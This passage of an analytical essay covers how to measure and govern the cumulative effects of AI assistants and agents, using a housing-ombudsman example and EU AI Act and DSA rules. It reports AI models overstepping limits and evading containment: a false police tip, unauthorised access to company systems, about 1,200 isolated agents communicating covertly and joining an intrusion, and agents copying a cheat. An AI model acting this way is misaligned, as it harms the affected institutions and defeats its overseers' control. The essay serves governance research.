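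The ratings are also relevant to the risk, seen in ChatGPT's flattering update, that training on users' approval rewards the wrong answers. Users rated conversations with potential for distortion more favourably than average, but not those in which they seemed to regret an action. The researchers used 360 invented prompts to test one step of such training with a preference model, which scores answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering answers by much.

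Outside researchers have since had limited access to similar data through a pilot that Anthropic (2026) describes. Groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only totals. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved handing over consequential tasks, although people set the direction in nearly three quarters. The wording of a question can change such results, and errors are hard to catch because nobody is allowed to read the conversations. The groups practised on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the real data.

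Even perfect logs from one company would leave out people who never used its system and what its users did elsewhere. Researchers can use logs to find conversations that deserve closer study, and a company that linked each user's logs over time, with consent, could follow changes in individuals. To estimate effects that spill over to non-users, researchers would still need data on those people.

### Simulated societies

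Researchers can have language-model agents play people in a simulation and run it a hundred times with different rules without harming anyone. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, warn that an agent can sound like a tenant without deciding as a tenant would. Developers judge such agents mostly by whether their conversations seem plausible, but forecasting the effects of a new fee requires agents that respond to money as people do. Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment gives reason to doubt that agents behave like people, since most of the models followed the crowd much more than people had.

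Seemingly technical details of a simulation can also decide its result. Suppose ten simulated tenants choose between two offices and each prefers the shorter queue. If they choose one after another, they split five and five. If they all choose at the same moment from the same information, all ten join one queue, and in the next round all ten switch to the other. Only the order of events differs between the two runs. Li and Tao therefore want researchers to specify who sees what, who acts when and which rules apply, instead of leaving this to the wording of prompts.

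Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that a society of agents needs individual goals, rules, autonomy and a large population with lasting interactions, and that existing systems have only some of these. For example, one simulation with 10,000 agents produced polarisation, but its agents had cooperative goals and its designers fixed the rules in advance. Adding the missing parts would make a simulation more realistic, but it would also make it harder to tell which of them caused a result. Lee and colleagues want to study agent societies for their own sake, so their agents don't have to resemble people. Someone who wants to use a simulation to predict what tenants will do, however, needs evidence that its agents resemble people.

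Simulations are most useful for deciding what to measure. For example, if a simulated backlog hardly changes when complaints double in length but grows sharply when tenants appeal more often, a field study should record appeals especially carefully. We can also trust a model somewhat more if it reproduces a past change that its builders didn't use to tune it.

### A measurement plan for the ombudsman

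The housing ombudsman wants to know whether AI assistants help tenants as a group, whom they harm, and whether its own stricter forms make more people depend on the assistants. All its cases go into one queue, so a complaint from one town delays complaints from every other town. To run a trial, the ombudsman would first have to give each of, say, 60 areas its own caseworkers and queue for 18 months. Otherwise, the areas would affect one another, and comparing them would not show the total effect.

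The study should follow tenants with damp homes whether or not they complain, because case files alone would miss everyone who gives up before filing. Researchers could recruit 200 such tenants per area from landlords' repair records and a household survey, and ask them every month whether the damp is gone, how many hours they have spent on the problem and whether they used AI. Asking tenants about AI use is imperfect, but it also covers forms and phone calls, which a text detector can't assess.

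The ombudsman then randomly assigns 12 areas to each of five levels, at which it offers 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of tenants a free assistant and help in using it. It can't stop the other tenants from using ChatGPT, so the study would measure the effect of additional use. If outcomes within an area have a correlation of 0.05, the 2,400 tenants at each level provide only as much information as about 220 unrelated tenants, because 2,400/(1 + 199 × 0.05) ≈ 219. The trial could therefore detect a large total effect but might miss a modest one.

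To estimate the loop gain, researchers can measure each half of the feedback loop separately. Caseworkers in the 60 areas are allowed to change their own forms, which shows how they respond to more AI use. In a separate set of areas, the ombudsman randomly assigns forms that require different numbers of documents, which shows how many tenants turn to an assistant because of the form. If 10 more users per 100 tenants lead caseworkers to require two more documents, and each extra document leads three more tenants per 100 to use an assistant, then 10 additional users lead to six more, a gain of 0.6. If each of the two estimates could be off by 20 per cent in either direction, the gain could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.86 and the multiplier from 1.6 to 7.4, so the ombudsman should spend more on measuring these two links than on a larger survey. It should also withdraw any form that noticeably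 reduces complaints from tenants with documented damp.

Every month, the researchers send the same 50 fictional cases to the most popular assistants and record whether each recommends a complaint, how long the draft is and whether it contains invented facts. They also note the date of every change to a model or a form. If complaints suddenly grow longer in all 60 areas, these records will help them judge whether a new model is a likely cause. With tenants' permission, they can link chat logs to case files to see which drafts led to repairs.

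The survey continues for two years after free access to the assistant ends. Some tenants will have stopped using AI by then, and the researchers can check whether those tenants still keep dated logs of their repair requests. They can also check whether caseworkers still require the extra documents. If caseworkers still require them in areas where AI use has fallen, the agents' effect has become part of the institution and no longer depends on anyone using the agents.

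## What do present rules capture, and what would better governance need?

The ombudsman's measurement plan depends on records that hardly anyone has to keep. Safety rules are usually written for cases where a product fails, a company is responsible for it and a specific incident causes the harm, as when a toaster catches fire. But if assistants from several companies together lengthen a queue, each may have worked as intended, and the harm did not happen on any particular day.

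Two European Union laws come closer to covering such effects. The AI Act regulates AI systems and the models behind them, and the Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines.

### What the AI Act counts

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
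- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU AI Act, a slow effect on millions of people could count as a systemic risk, because the definition does not require a single event. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 110 adds that systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe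 and Aleksandrov, 2025) also uses the term to include slow, large-scale erosion of society as well as sudden events such as blackouts.

Only some of the Act's duties are in force. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

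Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives them up to 15 days after learning of an incident, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" that harms people in several countries. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of this duty, but a law passed in July 2026 postponed most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The delay covers AI used in employment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), so providers of hiring tools probably don't have to report incidents yet.

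### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act lists systemic risks but does not define the term. The list includes the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children and people's mental well-being. Once the Commission has designated a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as very large, its provider must assess these risks at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The provider must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. The assessment covers how people use the service as well as how the company designed it.

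Researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to these companies' unpublished data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The project must study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. Such access is a better starting point for studying accumulation than incident reports, because researchers don't have to show that something went wrong before asking for data. However, a chatbot falls under these duties only if the Commission has designated it, or the service it belongs to, as a very large platform or search engine.

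### A surge in complaints

Imagine that the housing ombudsman is in an EU country. Its staff can close 1,000 complaints a month, and tenants used to send 900. Then three companies' assistants each bring in another 150 a month, so it receives 1,350 and its backlog grows by 350 a month. If any one of the three companies were removed, the ombudsman would still receive 1,200 complaints a month, and the backlog would still grow.

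The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts an incident as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would probably not have occurred without it. If the harm is that the ombudsman cannot keep up, none of the three companies caused it, though each may have caused one tenant to wait twelve weeks instead of ten. Which harm is considered hardly matters here, because a backlog that extra staff could clear is not irreversible, and a late decision on a damp flat will rarely have any of the other results that make an incident serious.

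It is also hard to find a responsible party. The Act places duties on "deployers", who use an AI system under their authority, but excludes people who use one for personal, non-professional purposes, as the tenants do. The ombudsman isn't a deployer either, because it only receives what the assistants produce. The companies behind the most advanced models must assess systemic risk, but a much weaker model can also write a convincing complaint, so these companies could argue that the surge is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

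### A slow shift in hiring

The AI Act fits hiring better. The draft guidance accepts indirect causes, and one of its examples is a recruitment system that discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity before the employer sees them. But it says a breach of fundamental rights should be reportable only if the interference is significant and large-scale. The Commission expects that, without this filter, reports that require no action would flood the authorities. The article *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about when an incident becomes serious.

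Organisations that have to report bias may each have too few records to detect a small one. Suppose half of the people on employers' shortlists are over 50, and new screening tools from five vendors lower that share to 47 per cent. An employer that shortlists 50 people a year would expect the share to vary by about 7 percentage points by chance, so it could not detect a 3-point drop. Across 40 such employers, or 2,000 shortlisted people, the chance variation is about 1.1 points, so the drop would be detectable. But no employer or vendor has to combine its records with those of its competitors.

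The rule on widespread infringements does combine harm across borders. It covers, for example, the same unlawful practice carried out by the same operator in at least three countries at the same time. Five vendors with the same slight bias would not meet that condition, because they are different operators. According to the draft guidance, the two-day limit applies to a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident.

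The Digital Services Act could help with part of the problem. LinkedIn, which the Commission has designated a very large platform, has to consider whether its job recommendations discriminate. But a screening tool that a vendor sells directly to employers is not a platform, so researchers cannot use this law to obtain its records.

### Who noticed the false tip?

Reporting deadlines are useful only if somebody notices an incident. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes unintended actions that the company's Claude models took on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In one case, a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website.

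The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police had not known about the tip. When they searched their records, they found it marked as spam, according to Anderson's (2026) *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. They called the delay "unacceptable", The Pulse of NH reports in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The model's instructions had ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

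Even if the EU's reporting duty had applied, Anthropic would not have had to report the tip, because it caused no serious harm. If the tip had caused serious harm, the 15-day reporting deadline would have run from 28 September. Nine days would have met that deadline, and the 72 days before 28 September would not have counted.

Anthropic says the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. The tip went to a spam folder and never reached the detectives, which limited its effect but also left the police unaware that an AI agent was using their form. A single false tip wastes very little time. If many agents sent them, investigators might start to ignore online tips, including true ones, and the present rules would not have helped them find out how the problem began.

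Affected organisations also missed more serious events. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three companies' systems during security tests. Two of the three companies had not noticed, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026). Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its tests. The search missed a fourth case, which Anthropic discovered in August while preparing transcripts for the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found the same four cases and no others as severe.

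All these events happened in the developer's own tests, and the developer held the best evidence about them. In one case, an outsider's request for records led it to look again. A false tip sent by a customer's agent would be harder to find, because the log might contain nothing to show that the tip was false.

### Marking what agents submit

An agent identifier could let an institution recognise which submissions come from agents. When an agent sends a form, its software would attach a code containing the company, the model version and a random session number. The institution would store the code with the form and could ask the company to look up the session if something seemed wrong. The identifier would also work for short forms, which text detectors can't assess. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list identification, liability, monitoring and authentication among the unsolved problems of governing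 agents.

Identifiers would miss much of the current surge in requests to public services, because people mostly have a chatbot write the text and then submit it themselves. A digital signature can prevent someone from forging an identifier but not from removing it, so a form without one might still come from an agent.

The main privacy risk is that a permanent code could link a tenant's housing complaint to their medical or tax forms. Using a new random number for each session would prevent this, as long as only the company could link the number to an account, and only under legal conditions. Identifiers might also reduce people's access to services if officials treat marked requests as less sincere, much as the admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written. An office could reduce this risk by storing the code where caseworkers cannot see it and using it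 only for statistics and investigations.

In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) object more broadly that identity, registration and licensing systems respond to automated decisions by adding more automated control, which leaves less room for human judgement. This is a good reason not to let software block every agent without a valid code, but it is less convincing against a code that only creates a record, since a person can still decide how to act on the record. Almeida and colleagues themselves want people to record the goals they give to agents, so that others can trace who is responsible.

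### Records from institutions and companies

The companies can see what their assistants write, and the ombudsman can see how long complaints wait, but neither can see both. Reports from affected institutions would give the companies the information they lack. Each month, an office could publish how many requests it received, how long they were, how much staff time they took and how many it upheld, along with the date of every change to its forms.

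Such reports would be more reliable if officials did not have to guess which requests involved AI. Suppose agents file 20 of 1,000 complaints, and a detector catches them all but also flags 2 per cent of the other 980. It would flag about 40 complaints, about half of them wrongly. An office can avoid these errors by reporting changes in its workload and leaving researchers to study the causes. This would add work for offices that are already stretched, but many case-management systems already record dates and document lengths, and staff could measure the time spent on a random sample of 100 files.

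Shared usage data would fill the other gap. AI companies could give researchers weekly counts of conversations about, say, housing complaints in each region, along with the dates of any model changes. The Digital Services Act's procedure for approving researchers could serve as a template.

Totals can still compromise privacy. If a company reports 130 such conversations in a county, and a second table shows 127 in the county without one village, anybody can work out that the village had three. Companies can prevent this by always using the same large areas or by adding random noise to the counts, though both make small local effects harder to find. Companies may also object that usage figures are trade secrets and expensive to prepare. Limiting the reporting duty to the largest companies and restricting who sees the figures would address much of this objection. But usage data wouldn't show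 outcomes, such as whether a tenant's flat was repaired.

### Counting many small harms

A regulator could also set a threshold for the combined effect of many companies. In the ombudsman example, each company's assistant adds 150 complaints a month, and together they add 450. A threshold of 200 a month would therefore take effect only if it applied to the combined total. For the hiring tools, a regulator could combine the shortlists of all employers in a sector once a year and check whether any group's share had fallen.

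Crossing the threshold should start an inquiry, not lead directly to a fine, because the total doesn't show the cause. Rents may have risen, or the ombudsman may have advertised its services. The Commission is reasonably worried about receiving too many reports, but a single total every three months would create much less work than a report on every small harm.

The choice of what to count matters more. If regulators penalised companies for the number of complaints, companies would have a reason to make their assistants discourage tenants from complaining, even about mould in a child's bedroom. Regulators would do better to count harms, such as extra weeks of waiting, and publish them next to benefits, such as the number of complaints upheld. Someone would still have to decide how many weeks of delay are acceptable for each additional repair.

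### Releasing agents in stages

Reports and totals can show a change without showing whether agents caused it. If a company introduced a new function in some regions before others, researchers could compare the regions to help find out. For example, the company could let its chatbot draft complaints everywhere but file them automatically only in ten randomly chosen regions for the first six months. The company and the regulator would agree beforehand which results, such as a doubling of waiting times, would stop the expansion.

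The strongest objection to staging is that people in regions that have to wait lose access to something useful, and those who find forms hardest lose most. A short delay, a random order and exceptions for people with disabilities would reduce the unfairness but not remove it. Competitors that did not wait could also take the company's customers, so a voluntary scheme would probably not last. Even a legal requirement could not delay software that people run on their own computers with freely available models. Staging therefore makes most sense where an institution controls access, for example by opening its online form to agents in one region at a time.

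### Letting affected people decide

All these measures require someone to choose which effects count as harm. Officials may notice the longer queue but not the tenants who stopped complaining. Almeida and colleagues call for people to lead audits of agents and for those affected to take part in local trials. Tenants and caseworkers who helped design the monthly reports could point out missing figures, but they would need time and probably payment.

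Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a more formal system in which affected people can start or stop an agent by controlling its supply of computing power. Each person has a budget in a special currency and can spend it for or against the agent. The system takes the square root of each contribution c, adds the roots on each side and squares the result:

support = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

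This favours broad support over large contributions. In their example, five supporters contribute 4 each and one opponent contributes 36. The supporters contribute 20 in total, but their support counts as (5 × 2)² = 100, compared with 36 for the opponent. The agent may start if its support reaches a minimum and exceeds the opposition by a set margin. It then receives computing power for a limited period, up to a safety limit that no amount of support can raise. To continue, it needs a new decision, which can require a smaller margin.

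The formula works only if each person has one identity. If the opponent could pose as nine people contributing 4 each, the opposition would rise from 36 to (9 × 2)² = 324 for the same total contribution. Chandra and colleagues assume that a separate system prevents this. An agent might also manipulate the people who decide about the agent, which they regard as an unsolved problem.

The proposal also covers only agents with a definable group of affected people, reversible effects and results that someone can verify. An assistant run by the ombudsman might qualify, but a chatbot with users worldwide would not. Accumulation creates a further difficulty, because applicants who do not know a screening tool rejected them have no reason to vote against it. The proposal is a mathematical model and has not yet been tried in practice.

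### Rules for institutions made up of agents

Agents also increasingly work with one another, and the rules they work under may matter as much as the models. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) begins with a security test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. They found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into another company's systems. Törnberg proposes seven principles for designing institutions of autonomous agents and applies them to science. Five are part of MoltJournal, an experimental journal for research agents, which Törnberg designed and runs.

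| Principle | Example in science | In MoltJournal |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute in return for benefits | Submitting a paper costs credits earned by reviewing | Yes |
| Keep authority accountable | Editors must perform well, and authors can appeal | Yes |
| Separate different functions | Reviewers judge whether a result is sound, not how important it is | Yes |
| Keep judgements independent | Reviewers use different models and do not see each other's views first | Yes |
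| Reward criticism and correction | Replications earn credit, and published claims can lose their standing | Yes |
| Let people set the direction | People choose goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose methods | No |
| Learn and adapt | Researchers compare different rules and revise them | No |

MoltJournal shows that a programmer can turn five of these principles into working rules, but Törnberg reports no results on whether any of the seven improves research or keeps agents within their limits. Törnberg proposes testing this by giving similar groups of agents the same tasks under different rules. Researchers would measure the agents' achievements and their respect for human goals separately, since a rule could improve one and harm the other.

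In Vaid's study of cheating agents, fewer agents copied an accepted cheat when they saw a note that auditors had overturned it, but most still did. This supports rules for correction, but suggests that a correction comes too late for many agents that have already seen the example. Models from different companies share errors, which is a reason for caution about the rule on independence.

Some of the principles would not suit public services. A journal can require its authors to review other papers, but an ombudsman cannot make tenants decide three other people's complaints before submitting their own. Rights of appeal and independent second opinions would transfer more easily. Even so, an experiment with agents alone could not show how caseworkers would react to the new rules, so the ombudsman would need to try them in a few offices first.
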